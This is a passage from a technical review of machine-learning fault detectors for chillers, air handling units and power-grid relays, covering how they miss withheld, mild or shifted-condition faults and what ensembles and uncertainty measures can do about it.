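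Tan and colleagues do not explain this result, but a rough calculation suggests one possible reason. A fault from one wire to ground on a 25 kV line draws about 290 amperes through 50 ohms, 96 through 150 and 58 through 250. Withholding the 150-ohm faults therefore leaves a wide gap between the fault currents in the training data. If some load-switching events fall into that gap, a flexible model could learn to classify every current in it as healthy.

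Faults with different physical causes can also produce similar readings. The detector in *Beyond Control* (2019), designed to find refrigerant leaks from temperature readings, also identified ice forming in refrigeration units. In one of the cases shown, ice made the temperature rise much as a leak does. An engineer who sorted faults by cause would probably have expected the detector to miss the ice.

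### Choosing models by their performance on a withheld fault

Developers normally try many versions of a model with different settings, such as tree depth or network size. They keep the version that scores best on validation data, which are examples left out of training. If they choose those examples at random, every known fault type appears in both training and validation. The validation score then measures only how well a version recognizes fault types it was trained on.

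Tan and colleagues propose withholding a whole stratum for validation instead. They call the method *stratification-aware cross-validation*. It differs from the similarly named *stratified* cross-validation, which gives every part of the data the same mix of strata. With the refrigerant leak as the final test fault, the method works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside all leak data. Healthy data and five known faults remain.
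2. The developer withholds one known fault, such as condenser fouling, and trains each version of the model on part of the data from the other four faults and from healthy operation.
3. The developer tests each version on the withheld fouling data and on familiar data left out of training. Performance on the withheld fault has priority.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of the other known faults and chooses the settings that perform best over the five rounds.
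5. The developer averages the outputs of the five models trained with those settings and uses the average as the detector.
6. The leak data then serve as a test of the finished detector.

Withholding a fault type can change which model a developer chooses. Suppose the two-sensor machine from the previous section has two known faults, with mean readings at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the developer compares two designs. Design A learns a cut-off for each sensor whose readings help separate the known faults from healthy operation. With both faults in the training data, it raises an alarm when either sensor exceeds 2. Design B raises an alarm when a reading lies more than 3 units from the healthy mean in any direction.

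| Test | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on healthy readings | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Misses on a known fault, both faults in training | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Misses on the fault at (0, 4), withheld from training | 97.7% | 12.6% |
| Misses on a new fault at (−4, 0) | 97.7% | 12.6% |

If misses and false alarms count equally, design A scores better than design B on a random validation split. When the developer withholds the fault at (0, 4) from training, design A doesn't learn to use the second sensor and misses nearly all examples of that fault, so the developer chooses design B. Design B also does better on the new fault at (−4, 0).

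However, the method can only select from the available candidates. If every candidate ignored the second sensor, withholding a fault would reveal the weakness but not fix it.

### Averaging the models or retraining

After cross-validation, developers usually train one final model on all the development data, using the chosen settings. Tan and colleagues compared this with averaging the models from the cross-validation rounds. Both performed about equally well on familiar faults, but averaging missed fewer readings from the withheld fault types that were hard to detect.

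This is a little surprising, because each model in the average was trained without one of the known faults, while the retrained model was trained on all of them. The advantage probably comes from the models placing their boundaries in different parts of the space of readings. Suppose four models give a leak reading a score of 0.05 and the fifth gives it 0.90. The average, 0.22, would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5. Averaging therefore helps most when the threshold is low enough for one model's high score to trigger an alarm.

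### Comparison with random splits

Tan and colleagues compared their method with two standard ones: holdout validation, which randomly splits the data once into training and validation sets, and k-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the data into k parts and uses each in turn for validation. They set k to the number of strata in the development data so that k-fold and their method needed the same number of training rounds. On the hard strata, their method had clearly lower miss rates than either. They report no loss of performance on familiar data.

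The improvement could come from better settings, from averaging models that each trained without a different fault, or from both. The comparison does not show which, because every k-fold model trained on all the known faults, while every model in the new method trained without one of them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by choosing settings with the new method and then training the final ensemble on random splits. If most of the gain disappeared, the variety among the models would matter more than the choice of settings.

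The method also needs every faulty example to be labeled with its stratum, and it works better with many strata than with few. In the spring air-handling data, each model still had nine known faults to learn from after the developer withheld one for the final test and another for validation. In the grid data divided by location, each model had faults from only one location.

### Weaknesses of the study

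The study by Tan and colleagues swaps the healthy and faulty cases in its formulas for the two error rates. As printed, the miss rate is the share of *healthy* cases without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of *faulty* cases with one. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026), in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, print both formulas with the groups in the correct places.

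The mistake almost certainly affects only the printed formulas. If the calculations had used them, a detector with false alarms on 10% of healthy cases would have had a "miss rate" of 90%, not the values near zero that the study reports for most strata. A smaller mistake in the appendix swaps the descriptions of two chiller faults, so that a leak appears to add refrigerant and an overcharge to remove it. An earlier paper by Jin and colleagues describes both faults correctly.

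A more serious concern is that the researchers used test data to choose their model settings. They tried a wide range and kept the five that gave the "highest test scores", which makes the results look better than they would on fresh data. The paper doesn't say whether those scores included the withheld fault. If they did, the reported miss rates are lower than a developer with no examples of that fault should expect. Otherwise, the effect on the results for withheld faults is probably small.

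The study also does not show how much of each miss rate comes from leaving the fault out of training, since some faults are hard to detect even when the training data include examples. The withheld chiller data include the mildest severity of each fault, and the missed readings may come mostly from those mild cases. The clearest test would compare the miss rate on condenser fouling with and without fouling in the training data, but the published plots give only the miss rates for faults left out of training.

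For the air handling units, withholding a fault may also have withheld all the data from a particular day. In the version of the data used by Li and colleagues, each fault has 720 samples, the number of minutes in the units' working day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. If each fault came from a single day, the detector also had no examples of that day's weather. The withheld fault could then look unusual for reasons unrelated to the defect, making it easier to catch than the same fault on an ordinary day.

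The list of 44 strata omits two important faults. One is excess oil in the chiller, which the ordinary neural network in the 2019 experiment mostly missed. The other is a broken wire lying on the ground, which the grid simulation includes but the study did not withhold as a separate type. The simulation may be imperfect, since Cui and colleagues warn that existing models of high-impedance faults do not produce satisfactory waveforms.

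### Later experiments

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) tests ways of finding defects in short blocks of data from ATLAS, a large particle detector at CERN. The researchers inserted several types of artificial defect and trained a model repeatedly, leaving out a different type each time. The model found only 17.4% of defects of the omitted types, while a simple scan of the data found 24.5%.

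However, the scan itself missed about three quarters of the defects, so many of them must have been hard to find by any method. The model's high miss rate is due to the defects' faintness as well as the lack of training examples.

Forcing the model's score never to fall as certain warning signs grew stronger made almost no difference to how well it detected the missing types, probably because other inputs could still lower the score. A model trained only on generic artificial defects, with none of the specific types, did better and found 35.7% of all defects. In this case, broad but crude examples helped more than realistic examples of other fault types.

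Several recent studies of industrial equipment and power grids withheld something other than a fault type. For their standardized framework, Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on grid faults from one range of resistance and tested them on another. A neural network's score for identifying the class of fault changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates of the fault's position were less reliable, and one tree-based model's average error rose to 16.8% on the higher resistances, although it fell slightly on the lower ones. These results agree with the finding that most withheld impedances on the 25 kV feeder were easy, but they do not measure missed faults.

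*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) withheld an operating condition and obtained 100% accuracy on one bearing dataset and 40.6% on another. *Unsupervised learning approach for detection and discovery of unseen faults* (Elbeltagy, 2024) tested a system on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant commonly used as a benchmark for fault detection. The system was trained only on normal operation, so the results do not show how often a supervised detector misses a withheld fault. New tests on buildings need suitable data, and *Labeled Datasets for Air Handling Units Operating in Faulted and Fault-free States* describes well-labelled examples of real fault symptoms as scarce.

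Even a well-run experiment can withhold only known faults. Engineers chose the chiller faults because they are frequent or costly, and introduced each one separately under controlled conditions. A new fault may involve two defects at once, or a part that nobody thought to test. The ATLAS researchers acknowledge a similar limit, noting that their missing types were new patterns produced by familiar mechanisms. Detectors could therefore miss unanticipated faults more often than they miss withheld ones.

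## Faults milder than the training examples, and what model uncertainty reveals

A mild fault changes a machine's readings less than a severe one, so its readings lie between the healthy and severe-fault readings. A detector trained only on healthy machines and severe faults has to separate healthy from faulty readings in that range without any examples from it.

In the two-sensor machine, the known fault raises the mean of x₁ from 0 to 4, and the trained detector triggers an alarm when x₁ exceeds 2. Suppose this fault develops gradually and the training data contain only its final stage.

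| Stage of the fault | Mean of x₁ | Misses, alarm above 2.00 | Misses, alarm above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full severity | 4 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Three quarters | 3 | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Half | 2 | 50.0% | 23.6% |
| One quarter | 1 | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The lower threshold catches more faults at every stage, but it raises the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 10%.

If the severe fault lies farther from healthy operation, the training data constrain the boundary even less. With the severe mean at 10, a cut-off of 3 misclassifies about 0.13% of healthy readings and almost no severe ones, while a cut-off of 7 does the reverse, so both fit the training data about equally well. But a fault at 40% of full severity has a mean of 4, and the detector misses 16% of its readings with a cut-off of 3 and 99.9% with a cut-off of 7.

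Jin and colleagues plotted the chiller readings in two dimensions and found that the mildest faults often lay closer to healthy operation than to the severest stage of the same fault. Refrigerant leaks, overcharges and condenser fouling were the closest to healthy operation. Leaks and fouling were also the two chiller faults that were hard to detect when the training data left them out entirely.

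### How control loops hide mild faults

Many machines correct their own deviations, which can remove the most obvious sign of a fault. Suppose an air handling unit has to supply air at 13 °C, and the air reaches its coils at 20 °C. The air passes a heating coil, whose valve is closed, and then a cooling coil. The cooling coil lowers the air temperature by 14 °C when its valve is fully open and, for simplicity, by a proportional amount when the valve is partly open.

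Now the heating valve starts to leak. Hot water enters the heating coil and warms the air, and the controller opens the cooling valve further to compensate.

| Warming caused by the leak | Air entering the cooling coil | Cooling valve | Supply air |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 50% open | 13 °C |
| 2 °C | 22 °C | 64% open | 13 °C |
| 5 °C | 25 °C | 86% open | 13 °C |
| 7 °C | 27 °C | 100% open | 13 °C |
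| 9 °C | 29 °C | 100% open | 15 °C |

The supply temperature stays on target until the cooling valve is fully open. A detector trained only on the 9 °C leak could separate it perfectly from healthy operation using only the supply temperature, but it would then miss every other leak in the table. Even the 2 °C leak wastes heat and increases the cooling work by 29%.

The cooling valve's position contains evidence of the smaller leaks, but only in combination with other readings, because a healthy unit also opens the valve to 64% when the incoming air is at 22 °C. The detector therefore has to compare the valve position with the temperature of the air before it reaches the heating coil. If the detector can distinguish severe leaks from healthy operation in the training data without that comparison, it may never learn to make it.

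Noise filtering can hide mild faults too. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) describes a model of heating and cooling equipment that reliably detects a deteriorating temperature sensor only when the added noise exceeds ±2.0 °C. The model treats smaller changes as ordinary measurement noise and smooths them out.

### Grid faults that draw little current

On a power grid, the closest equivalent of a mild fault is a high-impedance fault. It may be as dangerous as a short circuit, but it disturbs the current far less. *Identification of High Impedance Faults Utilizing Recurrence Plots* (Bera, Pani and Kumar, 2025) lists dry asphalt, wet sand and dry grass among the surfaces that limit the current from a fallen wire.

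The simulated faults were on a 20 kV grid and had resistances from 50 to 300 ohms. The voltage between one wire and the ground is about 11.5 kV, so a 300-ohm fault draws roughly 38 amperes. Each of the larger loads on the same grid draws about 31 amperes. A relay that opens its breaker only when the current rises well above the normal load would not respond to this fault, because it adds only slightly more current than another large load would.

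The shape of the current can still reveal the fault. Electricity often crosses the poor contact as an arc, which conducts only when the voltage is high enough. The current therefore stops briefly each time it reverses, and its positive and negative halves can differ in size. The simulation reproduces this with diodes and voltage sources, and varies the resistance at random every 0.2 milliseconds. A detector trained on ordinary short circuits can rely on the size of the current without learning these details.

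When Bera and colleagues included 300 high-impedance faults in their data, the best models separated faults on the protected line from everything else with 99.24% accuracy. A second model then distinguished high-impedance faults from other faults with up to 98.26% accuracy, although a neural network reached only 71.88% on this task.

These detectors also had an advantage over a single relay because they used the difference between the currents at the two ends of the line. Load current enters at one end and leaves at the other, so it mostly cancels out, leaving the current that escapes into the ground. The data included only 40 cases of normal operation, so the test gives little information about false alarms.

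### Training on the severest chiller faults

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led three studies that measured how detectors trained on severe chiller faults handle milder ones. The studies used the same six faults and sixteen measurements as the earlier chiller experiments, with severity levels from 1 (mildest) to 4.

| Date | Severity levels in training | Milder levels in the test | Models |
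|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | One network, with and without Monte Carlo dropout |
| July 2020 | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | Ensembles of trees and networks, dropout networks |
| August 2020 | 3 and 4, with varying amounts of 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Ensembles of trees and networks |

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally, all the units are active once training ends. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching units off at random during use and runs the same reading through the network many times. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction, and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

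In the February 2019 study, Jin and colleagues ran every reading through the dropout network 100 times, switching off each unit with a probability of 10%. They then listed the chiller's possible states for each of 12 cases (six faults at levels 1 and 2). Each network's list contained every state with a probability above 20%, and the dropout network's list also contained states whose probability varied unusually widely between runs.

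The plain network listed the true fault in two of the 12 cases, only a wrong fault in three, and only normal operation in seven. For one of these seven, low evaporator water flow at level 1, the study's table shows only normal operation, but its text describes the network as choosing another fault.

The dropout network listed the true fault in all 12 cases. For a slight refrigerant overcharge, its average output indicated normal operation with high confidence, but the wide variation in the probabilities of both "normal" and "overcharge" was evidence of the fault.

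That perfect score is less impressive because nine of the 12 lists also included normal operation, and some named four of the seven possible states. Four states picked at random would include the right one more than half the time. The study reports little variation on healthy readings, but it gives no false-alarm rate for the lists.

*Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, July 2020) tested far more models. At a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, the detectors caught nearly all level-4 faults but only about half of the level-1 readings.

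A common decision rule picks the state with the highest probability, which can hide a fault when several faults share the remaining probability. If "normal" gets 40% and three faults get 20% each, this rule chooses "normal" even though the faults total 60%. The researchers instead set a threshold on the probability of "normal" to meet a false-alarm limit. With large ensembles of trees, this increased detection of the mildest faults by about 15 percentage points.

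Under the highest-probability rule, larger ensembles caught fewer of the mildest faults. The researchers examined two ensembles of 64 models and found that the members with the lowest errors on familiar data each beat the full ensemble on level-1 faults. The full ensemble did worse because it averaged good models with poor ones.

The repeated runs of a dropout network caught nearly the same mild faults, and dropout did slightly worse than the ensembles. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) later found that ensembles also recognized unfamiliar bearing data better than a dropout network did. A review in *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites research that attributes dropout's weakness to the close correlation between its predictions.

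*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that dropout often underestimates a model's uncertainty and that the result depends on the dropout rate, which a developer cannot tune on unseen faults. In the 2019 study, the researchers raised the rate until performance on familiar data began to fall, then settled on 10%.

*Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, an August 2020 study by Jin, Tan and colleagues, counted levels 3 and 4 as severe. Miss rates on severe faults were close to zero. Ensembles of 25 models missed fewer mild faults than single models, and even ensembles of five did substantially better. Adding a small amount of mild-fault data to the training set also helped greatly. The study plots these results without giving exact figures.

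*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes a method that could supply such examples where no recordings exist. The method generates artificial signals that a classifier rates at a chosen probability of being faulty, including probabilities between clearly healthy and clearly faulty.

### Two measures of uncertainty

The August 2020 study compared two ways of scoring an ensemble's uncertainty. Suppose K models give a reading the scores y₁, …, y_K, with average ȳ, and the ensemble raises an alarm when ȳ exceeds the threshold τ. The first measure is the closeness of the average to the threshold:

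u_close = 1 − |ȳ − τ|

The second is the variance among the models:

u_var = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (yₖ − ȳ)²

The study's printed variance formula omits the square on the differences. Without it, the positive and negative differences cancel and the result is always zero, so the omission is almost certainly a printing error. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) includes the square in a similar formula.

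The table shows both measures for three readings, each scored by five models, with a threshold of 0.5. All three average scores are below the threshold, so the detector reports every reading as normal. A developer might ask for a second look when closeness exceeds 0.90 or variance exceeds 0.05.

| Scores from the five models | Average | Closeness | Variance | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.42, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.001 | Closeness |
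| 0.05, 0.90, 0.02, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.141 | Variance |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0 | Neither |

In the first row, every model's output is inconclusive, but the outputs are nearly the same, so the variance is tiny. In the second, one model strongly indicates a fault, but the other four do not, so the majority vote is healthy. The third looks like an ordinary healthy reading.

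Closeness depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the first reading would trigger an alarm, and the second would fall 0.02 below the threshold, giving it a closeness score of 0.98.

### Sending uncertain readings to an inspector

An inspector normally examines only the equipment that triggers an alarm, so nobody checks the faults that the detector misses. Jin and colleagues propose sending some of the readings reported as normal for inspection as well:

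1. The detector scores all readings, and those above the threshold go to the inspector as alarms.
2. An uncertainty measure ranks the remaining readings.
3. The inspector also examines the most uncertain of these, up to a fixed share that depends on the available staff and money.

The developer sets the uncertainty cut-off using the same data used to build the detector. With a budget of 2%, for example, 2% of the readings reported as normal in those data exceed the cut-off. That share can change once the detector is in use. Unfamiliar weather might make many healthy readings uncertain and give the inspector more work than planned.

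Suppose a detector reports 10,000 readings as normal, but 100 of them are faulty. The inspector can review 2% of them, or 200 readings. If 60 of those are faulty, the inspector finds a fault in 30% of the readings reviewed and misses 40 faults. A random selection of 200 would contain only about two faults.

The study calls this share *false negative precision*. It depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 10,000 readings were faulty, even a perfect ranking could not raise the share above 5%.

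Results from the chiller data are likely to look better than results from a working building, where healthy readings would greatly outnumber faulty ones. According to *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data*, the dataset has about 5,000 readings for each severity of each fault and somewhat over 30,000 healthy ones. The six faults at their two mildest levels thus supply about 60,000 readings, about twice as many as healthy operation.

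*Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025), a medical study that is a rare example with printed counts, used Monte Carlo dropout to filter out unreliable results from a rapid test. It reports that the filter removed seven of 11 wrong results, six of them missed cases, along with three correct ones. However, the paper's accuracy figures fit the removal of six wrong results, not seven. The researchers also tuned the filter's cut-off on these samples, which makes it look better than it would on new ones.

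For readings below the threshold, ranking by closeness to it gives the same order as ranking by average score. Reviewing the closest readings is therefore the same as adding a second, lower threshold and having the inspector check its alarms before anyone acts on them. This makes good use of the existing scores but adds no new evidence. Variance can add evidence, because the models can disagree more on one reading than on another with the same average.

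The procedure suits slow faults. A chiller that records data every ten seconds produces 8,640 readings a day, so an inspector would need to review whole periods of operation instead of single readings. Relays act too fast for human review, but a fallen wire that draws too little current to trip a breaker may stay live long enough for someone to investigate.

### Closeness for mild faults, variance for unseen types

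In the August 2020 study of mild faults, closeness missed fewer faults than variance did, and a larger share of the cases it flagged were faulty. Reviewing every case flagged by either measure did little better than using closeness alone, because variance mostly flagged the same faults.

Tan and colleagues got the opposite result when they withheld whole strata, with variance leaving fewer faults undiscovered. They deferred the explanation to future work.

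A likely explanation is that mild faults lie between healthy operation and the severe faults that all the models were trained on. As a fault develops, most models' scores rise together, so their average is a good guide to severity. The variance between scores also tends to rise towards the point midway between the two conditions, but an estimate of variance from only five or ten scores is unreliable.

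An unseen fault type may lie off that path, where the models have no shared training examples. One model may use a measurement that reveals the fault, while the others don't use that measurement. The scores then have a low average and a high variance, as in the second row of the table.

Tan and colleagues probably strengthened this effect by leaving a different known fault out of the training data for each model in their ensembles. If the new fault resembled one of these known faults, the models trained on that fault would tend to raise an alarm, and the model trained without it would not.

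Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for closeness. They assume that the models' scores for a reading follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From this, they prove that the expected gap between a milder and a more severe case is larger for the average score than for the variance. However, the two measures have different scales. Multiplying every variance by 100 could reverse the comparison without changing which readings rank highest, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

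Research on other data gives mixed support for using disagreement between models to find unfamiliar inputs. The review in *Beyond a Single Signal* cites a 2022 study in which a measure of disagreement greatly outperformed total uncertainty, which also includes each model's own uncertainty. But in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, disagreement between three kinds of model added little when the bearings ran at an unfamiliar speed. A single linear model's confidence identified errors better than any of the ensemble's measures.

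### When all the models agree

Neither measure can flag a fault that every model confidently scores as normal (the third row of the earlier table), and adding more models of the same kind would not change this.

Such agreement is likely when the models share a blind spot, as they would for the two-sensor machine's faults at (0, 4) and (−4, 0). Training on different random samples does not help, because none of the samples contains the missing fault.

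Very mild faults can cause the same failure. Suppose the severe fault has a mean of 10 and five models place their cut-offs between 3 and 7. Their outputs differ for a reading of 5, but all five classify a reading of 2 as healthy. Jin and colleagues describe this problem for level-1 chiller faults and recommend making the individual models more sensitive, which moves their cut-offs closer to the healthy data.

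The bearing study shows that agreement among models can be a poor guarantee of a correct prediction. At a speed absent from training, among predictions where the ensemble appeared fairly certain, it was wrong in 63.7% of those where its three models disagreed and 28.2% of those where they agreed. These errors include confusion between fault types as well as missed faults.

Some newer systems report disagreement between models as a separate result. Mohammadi and colleagues train several networks to predict the measurements a healthy machine should produce. If the predictions differ too much, the system reports that the machine is "out of range" instead of judging its condition. If they agree and the actual measurement is close to the prediction, the system reports "no conclusion", because a fault could still be present.

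Mohammadi and colleagues designed this mainly to prevent false alarms, so an out-of-range result replaces an alarm. A fault that pushes the machine into unfamiliar conditions could therefore go undetected unless someone investigates these results. The researchers also caution that it is not always clear when an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

### Inspectors can miss faults too

Both August 2020 studies assume that the inspector correctly identifies every missed fault sent for review, so their counts of remaining faults are best-case figures.

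In the earlier example, the inspector received 60 of the 100 missed faults. An inspector who recognized only 70% of them would find 42 and leave 58 undiscovered, while a perfect inspector would leave 40. If the inspector also mistook 5% of the 140 healthy cases for faults, the review would lead to seven needless repairs.

Inspectors are most likely to overlook mild faults. In the air handling unit with the 2 °C leak, the supply air is exactly on target and the cooling valve is within its normal range. To find the leak, the inspector has to command the heating valve closed and measure the air temperature on both sides of the heating coil. An inspector who looks only at the readings the detector uses may well also classify the unit as healthy.

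## New operating conditions, locations and machines

A detector can miss a fault it was trained to catch if the equipment now runs under a condition missing from the training data. The fault may change the readings by as much as before, but from a different starting level.

In the two-sensor machine, the detector raises an alarm when x₁ exceeds 2, because the training readings centred on 0 for the healthy machine and on 4 for the known fault. Suppose a new operating condition, such as a different load, shifts all x₁ readings, healthy and faulty, by the same amount.

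| Shift in x₁ | Healthy mean | Known-fault mean | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 1 | under 0.0001% | 84.1% |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| None | 0 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| +1 | 1 | 5 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| +3 | 3 | 7 | 84.1% | under 0.0001% |

The same gap in the training data can therefore cause misses or false alarms, depending on the direction of the shift.

In every row, the known fault is still 4 units from healthy operation, so moving the threshold by the same amount as the readings shifted restores both error rates to 2.3%. A developer can estimate the shift from healthy readings alone. The average of 25 independent readings is typically within about 0.2 of the true mean, and a threshold that is off by 0.2 gives error rates of about 1.4% and 3.6%.

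This correction fails if the new condition changes the fault's effect. Suppose healthy readings stay centred on 0, but the fault now raises x₁ by 1 unit instead of 4. The detector misses 84.1% of the fault's readings, and healthy data from the new condition contain no sign of the problem.

### Faults that appear in only one control mode

The season can completely hide a damper stuck near its minimum position. For example, suppose an air handling unit mixes outdoor air with return air at 22 °C, and the share of outdoor air equals the damper's opening. The controls keep the damper at 20% in winter and summer. In spring, they open it further, aiming for a mixture at 13 °C.

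| Season | Outdoor air | Healthy damper | Mixed air, healthy | Mixed air, damper stuck at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | −5 °C | 20% | 16.6 °C | 16.6 °C |
| Spring | 12 °C | 90% | 13.0 °C | 20.0 °C |
| Summer | 32 °C | 20% | 24.0 °C | 24.0 °C |

In spring, the faulty unit's cooling coil has to provide 7 °C of cooling that outdoor air would otherwise have provided. In the other two seasons, the fault has no effect on the mixed air.

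If the training data cover only winter and summer, every healthy example has the damper at 20% and mixed air between 16.6 and 24 °C. In spring, the faulty unit fits that pattern, while the healthy unit has its damper at 90% and mixed air colder than in any training example. A detector could therefore pass the faulty unit and raise an alarm over the healthy one.

Tan and colleagues found the same kind of seasonal difference in real air-handling data, where one fault type was easy to detect in spring and hard in winter.

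Covering even one control mode takes many experiments. *Data-Driven Detection of Leaking Valves in Air Handling Units* describes 80 tests on a full-scale laboratory unit with different leak rates, fan speeds and water temperatures. Each test lasted 20 minutes, with data recorded every second, for a total of about 96,000 rows. But rows from the same test are similar, so the number of tests better indicates how many conditions the data cover. Trying every combination of just five leak rates, four fan speeds and four water temperatures once would take 80 tests.

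### From one relay to another

On a power grid, just moving a detector to another relay may expose it to unfamiliar readings. In the eight-relay experiment described earlier, Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues simulated a row of three buses, which are shared conductors where several lines meet. Two parallel lines connect each neighbouring pair, and each line has a relay at both ends, so the middle bus has four relays and each outer bus has two.

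The researchers trained one neural network for each of the eight relays and tested every network at every relay, for 64 combinations in total. They repeated the experiment with five sets of random starting values. For each network, they chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on validation data from the training relay. They used the same threshold at every other relay.

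The table applies the average error rates to 1,000 test windows, of which about 680 contain a fault, as in the full dataset.

| Result | At the training relay | At the other relays |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults, out of 680 | 271 | 216 |
| False alarms, out of 320 | 28 | 109 |
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 67.5% |
| F1 score | 0.730 | 0.734 |

The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. It hardly changed because the fall in missed faults offset an almost fourfold rise in false alarms.

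The errors depended strongly on where the training relay was.

| Training relay → test relay | Pairs | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bus | 16 | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| One outer bus → the other | 8 | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| Middle bus → outer bus | 16 | 67.0% | 16.6% |
| Outer bus → middle bus | 16 | 36.0% | 36.1% |

Networks trained at the middle bus missed few faults at the outer buses, mostly because they raised an alarm on most windows there. Raising alarms at random on 67% of windows would miss 33% of faults. These networks missed half as many, so their scores still contained useful information, but they had lost most of their ability to recognize healthy operation. In the worst pairing, the false-alarm rate averaged 90.8%.

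The study does not establish why the direction matters. One possible reason is that the networks received raw currents and voltages without rescaling. A difference in normal current between two locations could then raise or lower the score directly, as the shifts in the two-sensor machine do.

The networks still ranked windows almost as well at other relays. Averaged over the relays, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty window scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one fell only from 79.3% to 74.9%. This measure does not depend on the threshold, so much of the change in errors probably came from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold.

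Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues also tested whether a larger difference between two relays predicted more errors. They measured the difference by comparing the features that a network computed from healthy windows at each relay. Larger differences went with slightly fewer false alarms, with a correlation of −0.38. They suggest that a network that labels most healthy windows as faulty may compress them into a small region of feature space, which makes them look closer to the training data. The correlation comes from a single training run, but it is a reason to be cautious about using such differences to warn that a detector is failing.

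The sizes of these error rates are a poor guide to how real relays perform. The researchers chose a simple network as a baseline, and it had to detect faults anywhere on the simulated grid, whereas a real relay must usually trip only for faults in its own section. With a new window every 5 milliseconds, a false-alarm rate of 8.8% would mean about 18 false alarms a second, so even the best-placed detector in the experiment would be unusable in practice.

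### From one grid to another

Oelhaf and colleagues built the EvEMTBench benchmark to compare detectors across four simulated grids, with voltages from 20 to 345 kV. For each grid, they trained detectors on data with varied operating states and faults. They tested the detectors on new data of the same kind and then on a *shifted* dataset, which has the same grid layout but one fixed operating state and a preset series of faults.

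The benchmark scores detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty windows that a detector flags and the share of healthy windows that it does not flag. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never raises one, scores 0.50.

For each grid, the researchers compared detectors that used measurements from one end of the faulty line, both ends, or the whole grid. In each of these 12 cases, they selected the learned model with the best validation score. Eight of the selected models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. On the shifted data, several of these forests fell to a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 because they classified nearly every window as faulty, which gave them miss rates close to zero and false-alarm rates close to 100%.

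On familiar data, the selected detectors had missed roughly 19% to 26% of faulty windows on two of the grids, including the double-line grid where forests later failed. A developer who looked only at misses could have mistaken the forests' failure for an improvement.

The forests used summary statistics of each waveform, such as its average and maximum. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that the new conditions may have changed these values, but they did not test this separately. The fixed operating state may also explain why the failure was nearly total. When the operating state never changes, healthy windows before a fault are very similar, so if a forest classifies one as faulty, it will classify most of the others as faulty too.

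A much simpler detector, which raised an alarm when the largest of the three phase currents exceeded a fixed level, avoided this failure. On the double-line grid used in the eight-relay experiment, its balanced accuracy on the shifted data was 0.916, compared with 0.499 for the selected forest. The currents, which the forest also had access to, therefore still separated most faulty windows from healthy ones. On a 345 kV model of the New England grid, the gap was much smaller, with 0.914 for the simple detector and 0.886 for the forest.

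Other learned models also performed well. Forests kept a balanced accuracy of about 0.98 on the 20 kV grid, and several neural networks reached about 0.99 on the shifted data.

In another test, Oelhaf and colleagues trained neural networks on many randomly generated grids at one voltage and applied them to a different grid without further training. Balanced accuracy was often about 0.87 to 0.98. But when the networks had measurements from only one end of the line, those trained at 345 kV fell to about 0.50 on all the lower-voltage grids, and those trained at 20 kV fell to about 0.50 on the 345 kV grid. Results were more stable with measurements from both ends.

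Detectors transferred better between whole grids than between relays on one grid, perhaps because the two experiments differed in several ways. The networks in EvEMTBench were trained on many grid layouts instead of one location, and their measurements always came from the faulty line. The researchers also rescaled every window so that each current and voltage had the same average and spread, which removes differences in normal level between grids.

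Rescaling also removes information about the size of a fault current. If a fault is steady throughout the window, the detector has to rely on the shape of the waveforms and the timing between them.

The benchmark cannot show which change caused a particular failure, because the shifted data differ from the training data in both operating state and faults, and the training grids differ in voltage, frequency and amount of data. An unfamiliar dataset can also be easier than a familiar one. When Oelhaf and colleagues tested models on locating faults on the double-line grid using measurements from both ends, the average error fell from 16.1% of the line's length on familiar data to 5.2% on the shifted data, where faults occurred at only five positions.

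### Grids with more inverters

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. Oelhaf and colleagues explain in the introduction to EvEMTBench that inverters change both the size of fault currents and how they develop. An inverter can limit the current to a lower level than established protection methods assume.

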